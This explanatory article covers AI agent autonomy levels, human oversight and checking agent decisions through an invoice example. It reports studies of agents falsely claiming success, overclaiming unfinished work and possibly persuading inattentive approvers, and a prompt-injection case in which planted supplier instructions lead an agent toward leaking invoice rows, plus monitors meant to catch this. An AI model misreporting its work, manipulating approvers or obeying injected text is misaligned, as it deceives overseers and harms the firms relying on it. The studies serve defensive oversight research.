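# Human and AI partnership or autonomous digital workers: who is responsible for checking an AI agent's decisions

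## Assistants, AI agents and digital workers

Businesses use artificial intelligence (AI) in two broad ways. In the first, an assistant, which vendors often sell as a "copilot", drafts, advises or proposes, and a person decides what to do with the result. In the second, the system receives a goal and works towards it over several steps, taking actions such as sending an email, changing a database record or making a payment. A system that can do this and runs on a language model is an AI agent. When a company gives an agent a whole job function and lets it make the intermediate decisions, the software industry calls it a digital worker.

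Assistants and digital workers will both sometimes be wrong. Leading AI systems match experts on some examinations but still fail at some basic tasks, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), a scientific review by an international group of experts. An assistant's wrong proposal reaches a person before it has any effect, whereas the first sign of a digital worker's mistake may be a payment that has already left the bank. Choosing between the two therefore largely means deciding how much checking happens before the system acts, and who or what does it.

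### How an agent works through a task

A large language model (LLM) is a program that has learned patterns from huge amounts of text and produces text in reply to text. It cannot make a payment, for example, on its own. Developers turn it into an agent by giving it tools and surrounding it with software that the *International AI Safety Report 2026* calls "scaffolding". A tool is a function in another system, such as searching a mailbox, reading a row in a table or submitting a transfer. The model writes a request that names the tool and fills in the details. The surrounding software runs the request and adds the result to the model's input, and the model then writes its next request. *Building effective agents*, a guide from Claude's developer, Anthropic, describes agents as typically just "LLMs using tools based on environmental feedback in a loop".

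Suppose a firm uses an AI agent to handle its supplier invoices. The agent can access the accounts mailbox, the purchasing database, the warehouse's delivery records and the payment system. The finance manager tells it in plain English to pay valid invoices by their due date. A packaging supplier then bills the firm $4,800 for 400 cartons at $12 each.

The agent plans to read the invoice, find the purchase order (the firm's own record of what it ordered) and the delivery record, compare the three, and then deal with the payment. Its first tool call, to the purchasing database, returns an order for 400 cartons at $12 each, which matches the invoice. Its second, to the delivery records, shows that the warehouse counted 380. Neither the plan nor the finance manager's instruction covers this mismatch, so the agent has to choose whether to pay the full bill, pay $4,560 for the cartons that arrived,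 hold the invoice and write to the supplier, or ask someone in the office.

Anthropic's *Trustworthy agents in practice* (2026) describes a similar case. Asked to file receipts from a business trip, Claude would transcribe each photo, extract the amount and vendor, categorise the expense and submit it. If the expense system then flagged a hotel charge for exceeding the nightly cap, Anthropic says Claude might recognise that it does not know the cap and ask whether to fetch the company's expense policy before trying again. The example is hypothetical and illustrates how Anthropic wants the agent to behave.

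An agent "decides", whether or not it has a mind, when the model's output determines what happens next and no person determined it beforehand. The lack of a prior human decision separates agents from what Anthropic calls workflows, in which a language model does some of the work but programmers have set the path in code. If a programmer had written a rule that every short delivery puts the invoice on hold, the decision about the cartons would have been the programmer's.

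Definitions of an agent vary widely. Stuart Russell and Peter Norvig's textbook definition, cited in *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (2025), covers anything that can perceive its environment through sensors and act on it through effectors, which includes a thermostat. *ASTELD* (2026), a paper that proposes a classification scheme for agents, uses a far narrower definition. It requires a language model that keeps a persistent state between interactions, plans in several steps, calls external tools, and can act without a person approving each step. The *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026), from Singapore's government regulator, the Infocomm Media Development Authority (IMDA), is looser. It acknowledges that no consensus exists and lists common features instead: some degree of independent planning, decision-making and action, over multiple steps, towards a goal that the user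 defines.

*ASTELD* and IMDA differ on whether a system that waits for a clerk's approval every time is an agent. It fails the last condition in *ASTELD*, while IMDA counts it as an agent with little autonomy. IMDA's looser usage fits practice better, because the degree of autonomy is usually a setting.

### One agent, two set-ups

An agent's autonomy depends on its configuration, not on which tools it can reach. *How are AI agents used?* (2026), a study of 177,000 tools for agents, makes this point. IMDA similarly distinguishes between an agent's "action-space", the range of things it can do, and its autonomy, how far it can choose among them.

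When the invoice agent is set up as an assistant, it reads the bill, finds the shortfall and drafts a payment of $4,560 with a note about the missing cartons. A clerk checks the draft as closely as time allows and decides whether to release the payment. When the same agent is set up as a digital worker, with the same model and the same connection to the payment system, it pays the $4,560 itself and moves on to the next invoice. The difference can be a single permission. Anthropic explains that its products let users mark each action as always allowed, needing approval or blocked.

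Conversely, a fairly elaborate system of agents can amount to an assistant. In one of IMDA's case studies, the professional services firm PwC Singapore uses three coordinated agents to draft research and analysis sections for internal reports. PwC's guidance is to treat the output as a first draft, and staff review and approve it before anyone relies on it.

"Human in the loop", one of two phrases for the person's role, means that an action waits until a person approves it. The $4,560 stays in the bank until the clerk releases it.

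Human on the loop means that the agent acts without waiting for approval, while a person monitors it and can intervene. For example, an agent that handles payments sends each one unless the person monitoring the queue stops it.

Many arrangements fall in between, such as requiring approval only for payments above a set amount. Being on the loop takes more than a weekly report, because a clerk who reads through the past week's payments on a Friday is auditing them and may be too late to stop any.

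### From office robots to digital workers

The term "digital worker" is older than these agents. According to IBM's *What is a digital worker?*, it once described a human employee with digital skills, and the market only later applied it to software.

That software was robotic process automation (RPA), which performs routine office tasks by using the same screens a clerk would. TechTarget's *The evolution of RPA, from macros to process transformation* traces it from the macros of the 1950s through the programs that banks began writing in the early 1980s to capture figures from financial data services. Blue Prism, a British company that started in 2001, says it had solved the main technical problem by 2007 by having its software work through the ordinary user interface, which let it operate both old and new systems. In 2012 Phil Fersht, an industry analyst, wrote of "robotic automation", and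 later that year Blue Prism's Pat Geary added the word "process". The company, now called SS&C Blue Prism, claims credit for the whole phrase.

Leslie Willcocks, a professor at the London School of Economics, wrote in the LSE Business Review about seven years later that the phrase was meant for marketing from the start. He describes RPA as following rules to process structured data and produce a single, correct answer. An RPA robot handling the carton invoice would copy the quantities and amounts from fixed fields, compare them, and pay if they matched. If they didn't, it would follow its rules for a mismatch, probably by passing the bill to a clerk. The clerk, or whoever wrote the rules, would make any judgement about the twenty missing cartons.

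Willcocks found employees giving the robots names, characters and roles, including "digital worker". Vendors also used the label. Geary described Blue Prism's product as a prebuilt, automated "Digital Worker". Business Reporter's *The era of the intelligent digital worker has arrived*, an undated promotional article, described "a completely autonomous digital worker capable of making independent decisions" and credited the breakthrough to the same RPA software. If Willcocks's description of RPA is right, that software makes few, if any, independent decisions.

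Others promised less. IBM quotes a definition from the research firm Forrester in which digital workers act on a person's behalf while "leaving humans with control, authority and an enhanced experience". IBM's own example was Ocash, a "digital cash application specialist" for the finance department (cash application is the matching of incoming payments to the invoices they settle). Ocash ran the tasks best suited to automation and passed the rest to human staff.

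Language models gave the term "digital worker" more substance, and it came to be applied to AI agents. An agent that runs on a language model can read an invoice in a layout nobody prepared for and choose a response nobody listed. TechTarget's *Digital workers* separates assistants, which perform tasks on command, from digital workers, which carry out multi-step work without human intervention. Salesforce's *What Is Digital Labor?* uses a similar term, "digital labor", to sell AI agents. At a June 2026 conference, covered for the outsourcing and back-office trade in SSON's *Digital Colleagues and the Future of Work*, Google's Sharad Aggarwal urged his audience to stop viewing an agent as "an automation piece" and to "look at it as a digital worker".

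The World Economic Forum's *Digital labour ethics*, an opinion piece, uses the slogan "AI agents are labour, not software." This is literally false, since an agent is software, but the article draws some useful advice from it. It recommends that companies give an agent credentials, a defined scope, regular feedback and an orderly retirement, much as they would a member of staff.

### "Decision ownership"

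The clearest definition of a digital worker comes from 11x, which sells two of them for use in sales departments. Alice finds prospective customers, writes to them and books meetings, and Julian responds to people who make contact first. *What is a digital worker?*, an undated help page from 11x, defines a digital worker as an agent that "owns a complete business function end to end, making the intermediate decisions itself". The page gives the defining property as "decision ownership, not automation", because automation, on this account, repeats the customer's decisions.

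11x sorts products by what the customer still has to do. With a tool, the customer gives every instruction. With an assistant, the customer asks for something, such as a draft email, and reads it before sending it. With a digital worker, the customer supplies goals, knowledge and constraints. Alice, 11x's digital worker, then chooses a company to approach, researches it, writes and sends the message, and handles the reply. A person steps in only for exceptions and otherwise reviews a sample of outcomes. By 11x's rule of thumb, a system that stops producing value when the instructions stop is a tool or an assistant.

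For the invoices, this would mean that the finance manager sets the goal and the limits, the agent pays, and somebody checks perhaps one payment in twenty at the end of the month. At that rate, about nineteen in twenty wrong payments would go unchecked. Checking a sample can show that an agent makes mistakes too often, but it happens too late to stop any particular payment.

All of this is a seller's account of how customers should use its product, and it does not measure how the agent's decisions turn out. 11x does tell customers to define what the agent must not do and where it should send cases it cannot handle. Both of its products stop before the sales conversation, where a human representative "owns the deal".

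IMDA, which does not sell agents, describes most agents in companies as hybrids that combine fixed rules with some autonomy. For example, CodeBuddy, a coding agent from the Chinese technology company Tencent, can by default read files freely but needs a person's approval to edit them or run commands. IMDA also advises organisations to set checkpoints for human approval, which may be needed for irreversible actions such as making payments and sending communications. This advice would apply to Alice, which is designed to send communications without approval, and to the invoice agent if it paid a supplier unprompted. IMDA accepts the premise of 11x's business, that continuous human oversight of everything agents do becomes impractical at scale, but the two differ on which actions should wait for a person's approval.

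The word "ownership" is also ambiguous, because it can mean making a decision or being accountable for it. A representative who owns a deal does both, choosing how to pursue it and taking the blame if it falls through. 11x's digital workers own decisions in the sense of making them. IMDA and SSON both hold that the organisations that deploy agents, and the people in them, remain accountable for what the agents decide and do. The World Economic Forum article describes a class of labour that is itself "held accountable", but the measures it proposes, such as audit records and limits on access, are all the responsibility of the company's managers.

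The carton invoice raises two questions, which can have different answers. The first is who checks the $4,560, which could be the agent itself, the clerk, a rule in the payment system or a second model. The second is who answers for the result if the payment is wrong. A firm could leave every check on its invoices to software and still owe an explanation to a supplier it had underpaid.

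## Who decides at each level of autonomy

Assistants and digital workers are the two ends of a scale of autonomy, and most of the systems that companies run fall between them. Engineers drew up such scales long before language models existed. Sheridan and Verplank (1978), in *Human and Computer Control of Undersea Teleoperators*, reviewed the remote control of undersea vehicles and described levels of automation that shift more and more decisions from the human operator to the computer.

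Several scales now exist for grading AI agents, and they measure different things. *Defining AI Agents* (Lassiter and Bent, 2026) compares four. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel's scale, adapted from the levels of driving automation, grades how much a system can do without oversight. Morris and colleagues describe the AI's role, from tool to fully autonomous agent. The other two, from *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* and from the OECD, an intergovernmental body, describe what is left for the person to do. The "consultant" is the AI at level 2 on the Morris scale, but the user at level 3 in *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents*. A buyer can therefore learn little from a vendor's claim to sell a "level 3 agent" unless the vendor names the scale.

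### Five roles for the user

*Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents*, by Kevin Feng, David McDonald and Amy Zhang of the University of Washington, defines autonomy as the extent to which the developer intends an agent to operate without its user's involvement. The paper names each level after the user's role.

| Level and role | Who decides | Who checks, and when |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Operator | The user plans the work and makes the judgements | The user, before each action |
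| 2. Collaborator | User and agent share the planning and the work | The user, during the work, by editing it or taking over |
| 3. Consultant | The agent leads, guided by the user's advice | The user, on seeing the plan and whenever the agent asks |
| 4. Approver | The agent, except on actions reserved for the user | The user, before the reserved actions |
| 5. Observer | The agent | The user can read the log, but can only switch the agent off |

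The office would handle the bill for 400 cartons, of which 380 arrived, differently at each level. When the clerk is the operator, the clerk works through the bill and asks the agent to do parts of the job, such as finding the purchase order. The agent may suggest checking the delivery record, but it does nothing until the clerk agrees. Feng and colleagues place products sold as copilots at this level and recommend it for high-stakes work that needs expertise.

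As a collaborator, the clerk edits the agent's plan and splits the work with it. The agent might match the documents while the clerk, who knows the supplier, writes to ask about the missing cartons. The clerk can correct the agent's figures directly or take over partway through the task.

A clerk acting as a consultant has less control. The agent shows the clerk its plan and asks what the firm usually does about short deliveries. The clerk can pause the agent and ask for changes, but may be unable to edit the draft or take over the task. If the clerk answers "pay for what arrived", a person has still made the main decision, although the agent chose the question.

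When a person acts as approver, the agent also picks the answer. Before work starts, the finance manager lists the actions that need approval, such as all payments. The agent finds the shortfall, settles on $4,560 and asks the clerk to confirm. The clerk can refuse but isn't asked what the firm should do about the short delivery.

A human approval step does not by itself make a system an assistant rather than a digital worker. A system that drafts payments for a clerk to release is an assistant if the clerk directed the work, but it operates at level 4 if the agent planned the work and chose the amount.

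At level 5 the agent pays the $4,560 and records it. If the purchasing database is down, it looks for a way around the problem without asking anyone. The finance manager can read the log but can intervene only with an emergency switch that stops all of the agent's work, including correct payments. Feng and colleagues concede that the risks of such agents may outweigh the benefits in most cases, because small errors can compound over many steps. They allow for exceptions when the material is so complex that a person would add errors, or when the agent works in a closed environment and cannot affect the outside world.

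Automated industries have long had people in the observer's position. The National Research Council's *Supervisory Control Systems* (1983) described a growing number of jobs that gave operators "very high levels of responsibility and very little to do". 11x's digital workers, which send their own messages and pass exceptions to a person, fall somewhere between the approver and observer levels.

### Capability and permission

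In *Separating Capability from Permission*, Zheng, Dong and colleagues (2026) at the oil company ExxonMobil argue that when a firm chooses among these roles, an agent's ability should set only the upper limit on its autonomy. They give each system two grades: an autonomous capability level, from C1 to C5, for what it can technically do, and an allowed autonomy level, from A1 to A5, for what the firm permits. They compare this with human organisations, where an employee may be able to do a task and still need someone's approval first.

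Each allowed level has a nickname for the person's part in it:

- **A1, hands on:** a person calls on the agent for single tasks.
- **A2, instructions on:** the agent advises, and people carry out every action.
- **A3, eyes on:** the agent acts under supervision. Its actions need approval, a way to reverse them, or some means of limiting the damage.
- **A4, mind on:** people set goals and limits beforehand and do not approve individual steps.
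- **A5, mind off:** people set policies, and the agent makes the operating decisions.

Reviewers first assess the system's capability, which sets the highest level of autonomy they can allow. If the risk at that level is unacceptable, they choose a lower one. A system that is too risky even at A1 goes back for redesign. Zheng and colleagues add that an agent should not be allowed to operate at a level for which its organisation is not prepared to accept accountability. They hold that even at A5, accountability rests with the organisation that delegated the authority.

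ExxonMobil has held two of its systems one level below their capability. The first finds and repairs gaps in data from drilling sensors. It could work towards that goal unsupervised (C4), but the company runs it at A3 because unsupervised repairs could corrupt data that other systems depend on. The second helps engineers who review about 20,000 field reports a year. It could carry out tasks (C3), but ExxonMobil lets it only advise (A2) because its conclusions are hard to verify independently and a mistake in sizing equipment is largely irreversible once the equipment is down the well. These cases illustrate the company's reasoning but are not evidence that the chosen levels reduced errors. Zheng and colleagues leave evaluation of the framework to future work.

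The accountability rule also has a gap because it depends on what the firm is willing to accept. A reckless firm could accept the blame for an agent that underpays its suppliers, and the suppliers would still have to chase their money. Feng and colleagues suggest that an independent body issue an "autonomy certificate" stating the highest level at which an agent may operate. The developer would have to renew it if the agent's tools or surroundings changed, since access to a new payment system, for example, could change when the agent needs approval.

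### Autonomy and agency

Feng and colleagues use "agency" for roughly what IMDA calls an agent's action-space, the range of things it can do. An agent that can use only a calculator has little agency but may run all day without supervision, while an agent with dozens of tools may stop for advice before using any of them.

*Autonomy and Agency in Agentic AI* (Safin and Balta, 2026) divides agency into five levels, separate from the levels of autonomy. At the first level, the invoice agent could only summarise a bill that somebody gave it. At the second, it could use safe internal tools, for instance to flag missing fields, and at the third it could look up the order and the delivery count. At the fourth, it could create a pending payment that a clerk could easily cancel. The fifth level covers actual payments, final submissions and changes to official records, because these are hard to undo.

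On this account, whether an action can be reversed depends on the action itself, not on who authorised it. A clerk's approval may prevent a wrong payment, but it does not make the money easier to recover once it has been sent. A pending payment is easy to cancel even if an agent created it without supervision.

Safin and Balta argue that the two scales constrain each other. As autonomy rises, people have fewer chances to correct errors, so the agent should be able to do less damage. An agent that compares bills with deliveries all night and only reports mismatches can have high autonomy at modest risk. One that can pay suppliers may be acceptable if a clerk starts each payment. An agent that can use the payment system freely and without approval scores high on both scales, which they regard as the most valuable combination in theory and the hardest to deploy. They only outline this trade-off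 and have not measured at what point a combination becomes unacceptable.

Their scheme gives the finance manager more than one thing to adjust. If checking every payment takes too long, the firm can remove the approval step and let the agent create only pending payments, or have the payment system reject any amount above the purchase order. Either change reduces what the agent can do by mistake, without requiring anyone to watch it more closely.

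### AI in the loop and human in the loop

The label "human in the loop" can make it unclear who is in charge of the work. *A Decoupled Human-in-the-Loop System for Controlled Autonomy in Agentic Workflows* (Cheng and Cheng, 2026) draws on a distinction by Natarajan and colleagues, who found that many systems with this label are better described as "AI in the loop", where a person runs the process and makes the final decision while the AI supplies analysis or recommendations. Cheng and Cheng use "human in the loop" for systems in which the AI runs the process and brings in people selectively.

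With AI in the loop, the clerk goes through all the invoices and asks the agent for help with some of them. With a human in the loop, the agent goes through the invoices and passes some to the clerk, who may never see one that the agent wrongly considers routine.

The main risk also depends on who decides. A clerk advised by an AI may rely too heavily on a bad recommendation, so the firm needs to know whether the advice improves the clerk's decisions. When the AI makes the decisions, it may take the wrong action itself, so the firm needs to know how often the whole system makes mistakes.

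The OECD uses "human in the loop" only for systems that wait for a person's approval, and calls a system with no human involvement "human out of the loop". Cheng and Cheng use "human in the loop" more broadly, so a customer who reads it in a sales brochure should ask whether a person sees every payment or only the ones the agent sends them.

### Where the levels mislead

Suppose the clerk has approved 2,000 payments in a row. Each payment still waits for the clerk's formal approval, but the unbroken record could mean either that the agent has made no mistakes or that the clerk has stopped reading. The clerk is still deciding only if they would have refused a wrong payment. Otherwise, the agent is in effect making the decision, and the approval just delays the payment and makes the clerk the person to blame.

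Feng and colleagues list this "meaningless rubber stamping" among the unsolved problems of level 4. They also suggest that an agent whose aims conflict with its user's could gradually persuade an inattentive approver to allow risky actions. Whether people merely rubber-stamp seems to depend on what they are asked to approve. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users of Claude Code, the company's agent for writing software, approve 97% of requests to take a single action but reject 39% of the plans it presents. Those rejections show people making a choice, though some may reflect taste rather than a mistake in the plan.

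Supervision by another agent causes a different difficulty, because Feng and colleagues allow the "user" to be an AI. If a second agent must approve every payment the invoice agent proposes, the invoice agent operates at level 4 because it has an approver. But for the finance manager, who approves nothing, the two agents together operate at level 5.

The second answer, which grades the whole system, is the useful one for working out who decides. Safin and Balta likewise treat replacing a person with a sub-agent as an increase in the whole system's autonomy, and they warn that a sub-agent's errors are harder to attribute than a direct human decision. Zheng and colleagues also grade the combined system. In ExxonMobil's drilling-data system, each sub-agent reached only C3, but together they reached C4. A firm that grades its agents one at a time could conclude that all of them are supervised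 when no person supervises any of them.

Other agents decide when to involve a person. Safin and Balta call this escalation and contrast it with a checkpoint, which always stops the work at a fixed step. A checkpoint before payment would stop the $4,560 payment however confident the agent was. Escalation would stop it only if the agent noticed the missing cartons and judged them worth a question. If the agent misread 380 as 400, it would find no shortage and pay the full $4,800. Escalation is therefore partly a self-check, since a person sees the decision only if the agent recognises that it might be wrong.

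There are still good reasons for an agent to refer a case to a person when its confidence is low. Nobody can list every kind of difficult invoice in advance, and a clerk who sees only the doubtful ones has more time for each. Safin and Balta describe a public-sector system that sorts incoming documents and emails them to the responsible department. At first, an expert had to confirm each email. As the sorting became more accurate, the designers removed that step and sent an expert only the items on which the system's confidence fell below a threshold. Staff who received a misdirected document could also notice the mistake, whereas a supplier that is overpaid may not report it.

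### What people choose in practice

Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (February 2026) examined how people used Claude Code, which at the time required a person to approve each action by default but let users turn on full automatic approval. Users with fewer than 50 sessions turned it on in roughly 20% of sessions, and those who had reached 750 sessions did so in over 40%.

Experienced users also interrupted the agent more. Users with around 10 sessions interrupted it in 5% of turns, a turn being the stretch from when Claude starts working until it stops. More experienced users did so in around 9%. Anthropic interprets the two increases as a sign that many users move from approving every step (being in the loop) to letting the agent run and stepping in when it goes wrong (being on the loop). Someone who approves every step has little reason to interrupt.

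None of the five roles quite fits these users. They approve nothing in advance, but they can redirect the agent, while an observer can only shut it off. In Safin and Balta's adaptation of the five levels, the person at level 5 can intervene, which is closer to what happens in Claude Code. Level 5 can therefore describe a user who can correct an agent or one who can only shut it down, depending on which version is used.

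The rise in interruptions suggests that experienced users are still paying attention, but it does not give a detection rate, because the study did not count the wrong actions that nobody stopped. Not every interruption is a caught mistake, either. In a sample of interruptions, users were supplying missing technical context or a correction in 32% of cases, and Claude was slow, stuck or doing too much in 17%. Anthropic also acknowledges that experienced users may attempt harder work, and that software is unusually easy to supervise because people can test it before release. A finance department cannot run a similar test to catch a payment to the wrong supplier.

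Claude Code stopped to ask for clarification more often than people interrupted it, and it asked more than twice as often on the most complex tasks as on the simplest. The most common reason for stopping, at 35%, was to offer the user a choice between approaches, which treats the user as a consultant. Only 11% of stops were to get approval or confirmation before an action. Claude classified these reasons for Anthropic. Anthropic thinks the pattern suggests that the agent has some sense of its own uncertainty, but cautions that Claude may ask unnecessary questions or stop at the wrong moments. The figures also don't measure how often it should have asked but didn't.

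Besides Claude Code, Anthropic studied nearly a million tool calls by agents that its customers had built on its models. A person appeared to be involved in some way in 73% of the calls. Only 0.8%, or about 8,000, appeared irreversible, such as sending an email to a customer. People appeared to be involved in 67% of calls for complex work, compared with 87% for the simplest tasks. Anthropic treats its estimates of human involvement as upper bounds because Claude, which classified the calls, sometimes detected a person where there was none.

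In February, a new Claude Code user who kept the default settings approved every action. From 14 August 2026, Anthropic made "auto mode" the default for new sessions on its Pro, Max and Team plans, except for users who had already set a different default. In this mode, the user watches the agent work while a separate automated check decides whether to approve each tool call. The check is meant to block actions that are irreversible, destructive or directed outside the user's own environment. After three blocks in a row or twenty in a session, Claude Code goes back to asking the user.

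## What it takes to validate a decision

Validating a decision means establishing that it is permitted, correct and what the person or firm wanted. Once the agent has acted, somebody also needs to check whether the action happened as the agent reported. A decision can pass any one of these tests and fail another. For example, the automated check in Claude Code's auto mode looks for actions that are irreversible, destructive or directed outside the user's own environment, but an action can be a mistake without being any of these.

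### Four questions about one payment

**Was the action authorised?** Suppose a firm lets its invoice agent pay approved suppliers up to $4,000 without asking. The agent pays the $4,560 the firm owes for the 380 cartons that arrived. The amount is right, but the agent had no authority to pay more than $4,000 without asking.

An agent's authority can also depend on the current request. *Intent-Governed Tool Authorization for AI Agents* (2026) points out that an agent's standing permissions may allow a tool call that the user's current instruction does not. It is also sometimes unclear what an instruction allows. In a test from *Act on Your Behalf, Beyond Your Authorization* (2026), an agent had to send a booking agent some performance dates, and it added the venue, city, ticket tier and a short memo. A human judge thought this went beyond the instruction, while an AI judge accepted the additions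 as context.

**Does the decision meet the stated requirement?** An agent with a $5,000 limit would have the authority to pay the supplier's full bill of $4,800, which is the wrong amount. Accounts departments catch this error with a three-way match, which compares the purchase order, the record of what arrived and the supplier's invoice. The University of Texas at El Paso pays only when all three agree, according to its *Three-Way Match Frequently Asked Questions (FAQ)*. Otherwise it holds the payment until somebody resolves the mismatch, for instance with a revised invoice or a credit memo. Under that rule, the agent could not yet pay even the $4,560.

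**Does it serve what the firm wanted?** Suppose the firm's written rule is to pay for what arrived, but the finance manager has promised the supplier by phone to pay in full, because the other 20 cartons are due the next morning. Paying $4,560 is within the agent's authority and follows the rule, but it breaks the manager's promise.

Engineers have long separated these last two questions. NASA uses "verification" for checking that a product meets its specification and "validation" for checking that it does what the customer intended. The glossary from NIST, the US standards agency, separates the two less clearly. Its *verification* entry is mostly about specified requirements, but its *validation* entry lists several definitions, including one about a stakeholder's "true needs and expectations" and another about specified requirements. A buyer who hears that a vendor has "validated" its agent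 should therefore ask what the vendor compared it with.

Bhatia and Neuman (2026), in *Protecting the System, Stranding the User*, argue that software can confirm afterwards whether an action followed the rules but can only estimate whether it matched the user's intent, because nobody can observe the user's mind. They want systems to report pass or fail on the rules and a separate score for intent that is openly uncertain. The claim about intent seems a little strong for an office, where the manager can often just say what she wanted. But they also warn that feedback after the event depends on how things turned out, so a manager who sees that the short payment did no harm may call it fine.

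An agent can score well on the firm's own measure while defeating the measure's purpose. An agent scored on how many bills it pays by the due date might pay short deliveries in full to avoid a delay. According to *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (2026), no credential check detects this kind of failure. Validating a decision also requires knowing whose wishes count. Michael and Roesner (2026), in *How Agents Ask for Permission*, give the example of a customer service agent, which must serve many people without letting any one of them set its permissions. The same applies to the invoice agent when it gets an email from a supplier who wants the full $4,800.

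**Did it happen as reported?** The agent may correctly decide to pay $4,560, then tell the manager that the money has gone even though the bank rejected the transfer. Advani (2026), in *From Confident Closing to Silent Failure*, calls this "false success". In one example, an airline agent tells a customer it has processed a $686 refund, but the database has no record of it. In simulated customer service, false successes made up 45% of failures on airline tasks and 47% on retail tasks, but only 3% on telecom tasks, where the simulated customer could check the result independently. Advani suggests that this check may explain the difference, though one such setting is not enough to establish it.

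An agent can pass its tests and still fail at the whole job. *Characterizing and Detecting Unfaithful Work Reports by Coding Agents* (2026) describes an agent that passed 225 tests, uploaded its changes to the wrong place and reported "Done". *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents* (2026) found that agents that had not finished a review explicitly claimed to have completed it in 52.8% of cases and did not disclose the gap in another 27.5%. To find out whether a supplier has been paid, a firm should therefore check the bank's records rather than the agent's message.

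### Before, during and after

In accounting, a preventive control stops a problem before it occurs and a detective control finds it afterwards, as Graduate School USA's *Preventive and Detective Controls in Federal Award Compliance* explains. The US Government Accountability Office's *Standards for Internal Control in the Federal Government* (2025) tells federal managers to give preventive controls priority.

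The natural place for a preventive check on an agent is what Bhatia and Neuman call the commit point, the moment after which nobody can simply abort the action. For the carton bill, that is when the agent submits the transfer. A check at this point can compare the payment with the agent's authority and the three documents and estimate whether the manager would want it, but only a later check can confirm that the money arrived.

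Most of an agent's steps change nothing outside the agent. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) describes a run of 98 actions over 22 minutes in which only two had an outside effect. The agent renamed an account and sent a message to the wrong person. Someone checking just those two actions could have stopped the message without approving the other 96.

Checks during a task are meant to catch a mistake before the agent builds on it. Zhou, Roy and colleagues (2025), in *When Should Users Check?*, asked eight people to supervise agents and found that seven disliked checking only at the end. When the result was wrong, they had to search the whole history for the first bad step, and the agent had to redo everything after it. Most commonly, the agent's description didn't match what it did, such as when it reported selecting 4 July but the screen showed 9 July.

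Zhou and colleagues built a model to schedule when the user checks an agent's work. It weighs the time a check takes against the expected time to find an error, correct it and redo the work. In a test with 48 people and simulated agents, this schedule cut completion time by 13.54% compared with checking at the end, and 81% of participants preferred it. But the model accounts only for time and assumes that the agent can redo a wrong step, so it suits editing a picture better than paying a supplier.

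Stopping an agent halfway through a task can also do harm. Bhatia and Neuman imagine an agent that pays a holding deposit on a flat, then finds that a letting agency's system requires the user's full bank history. A security monitor correctly halts the task, and the user loses the deposit. A person could have negotiated, or decided that the flat was worth the loss of privacy. A firm that adds a check in the middle of a task therefore needs to decide how to handle the steps already taken.

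### How small errors add up

Long tasks give an agent more chances to go wrong. If each step succeeds with probability *p*, independently of the others, the chance of completing *n* steps without an error is *pⁿ*. For example, a hypothetical agent that is 99% reliable at each step would complete 20 steps without an error about 82% of the time (0.99²⁰). At 95% reliability per step, the chance falls to about 36%.

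By the same calculation, small improvements in accuracy per step are valuable. An agent that is 99% accurate at each step has an even chance of completing about 69 steps without error. At 99.9%, it has the same chance of completing about 690. *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (2025) uses this relationship to argue that short tests can understate how much a slightly better model helps on long tasks.

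Real agents do not follow the formula exactly. *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* found that step accuracy changes over a long task and that models may correct their own mistakes. *The Horizon Gap* (2026), a survey of research on long tasks, calls the assumption that errors are independent a "useful null model" rather than a confirmed law. In one simulated business it describes, capable models usually made a profit, but every model had some runs where it went badly off course and rarely recovered. A firm with an average success rate of 82% could therefore have many clean runs and a few disastrous ones.

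An early error can also make later checks seem more reliable than they are. *The Long-Horizon Task Mirage?* (2026) describes how agents reuse a wrong figure or assumption and produce work that is internally consistent but wrong. If the invoice agent misreads 380 cartons as 400 and saves that figure, every later comparison with the bill will show a match. Repeating the comparison won't catch the error unless somebody goes back to the delivery record.

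### When every step is allowed

Checking actions one at a time can also miss errors that are visible only when the actions are compared. Suppose the agent pays $4,560 for the cartons on Monday, and on Thursday the supplier sends the bill again under a new number. A check of Thursday's documents alone could miss the duplicate, and the firm would pay $9,120 for a single delivery.

*When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues, 2026) studies this problem with a different invoice task. A user asks an agent to reconcile supplier invoices and send an outside auditor "summary totals only". Partway through, instructions planted in a supplier's note lead the agent to copy the raw invoice rows into a file. The agent then asks for approval to send the file to the auditor. The tool and the recipient are allowed and the filename looks ordinary, so nothing in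 the request shows that sending the file would break the user's instruction.

A reviewer can recognise a cumulative violation only by connecting the request to earlier steps, whereas a local violation, such as a payment to a forbidden recipient, is visible in the request itself.

The proposed remedy is an approval screen that shows the reviewer the consequence of the action. It quotes the user's original restriction word for word and gives the exact tool, file and recipient. It also states that the attachment came from raw invoice rows and that approving the request would send it to the auditor. The reviewer judges whether this breaks the restriction and can open the records behind the statement. The screen marks any missing evidence as missing.

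The information comes from a separate monitor, which records what the agent does and ignores the agent's own account. Whenever the agent creates a file, the monitor records everything that went into it. Before a consequential action, the monitor compares the likely effect with the user's restriction and returns one of three verdicts: allowed, violation or unknown.

Hossain and colleagues tested four approval screens on 80 volunteers, 20 for each screen. Each person judged 12 requests, half of which broke the user's instructions.

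| What the reviewer saw | Forbidden requests approved | Legitimate requests approved | Median time per decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| A short description of the action | 55.0% | 91.7% | 16.3 seconds |
| The exact details of the action | 43.3% | 90.0% | 23.4 seconds |
| The details, the user's instruction and a log in time order | 32.5% | 87.5% | 38.6 seconds |
| The same facts, organised around the consequence | 24.2% | 85.8% | 33.2 seconds |

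Most of the improvement came from giving reviewers more information. There is weaker evidence that organising the information helped further. After adjustment, the new screen reduced approvals of forbidden requests by 7.9 percentage points compared with the log, but the 95% interval ranged from a 19.7-point reduction to a 3.8-point increase. Where the violation depended on a chain of several steps, reviewers approved 7 of 30 forbidden requests with either screen. The study was also exploratory, and a clerk who sees one bad request in a hundred may be less alert than a volunteer who sees six in twelve.

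The monitor did better when it could block actions itself. In 120 runs containing planted instructions, one agent carried out a forbidden action 52 times without the block and 6 times with it. For a second agent, the number fell from 58 to 7. Out of 120 legitimate tasks, the block also prevented each agent from completing four that it had completed without it. In a separate test, the monitor caught 69 of 80 cumulative violations, but only 16 when Hossain and colleagues removed its memory of earlier steps. These results come from two small models and scripted scenarios, and the monitor needs a complete record of the agent's actions, which a real office might not have.

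### What a "pass" is worth

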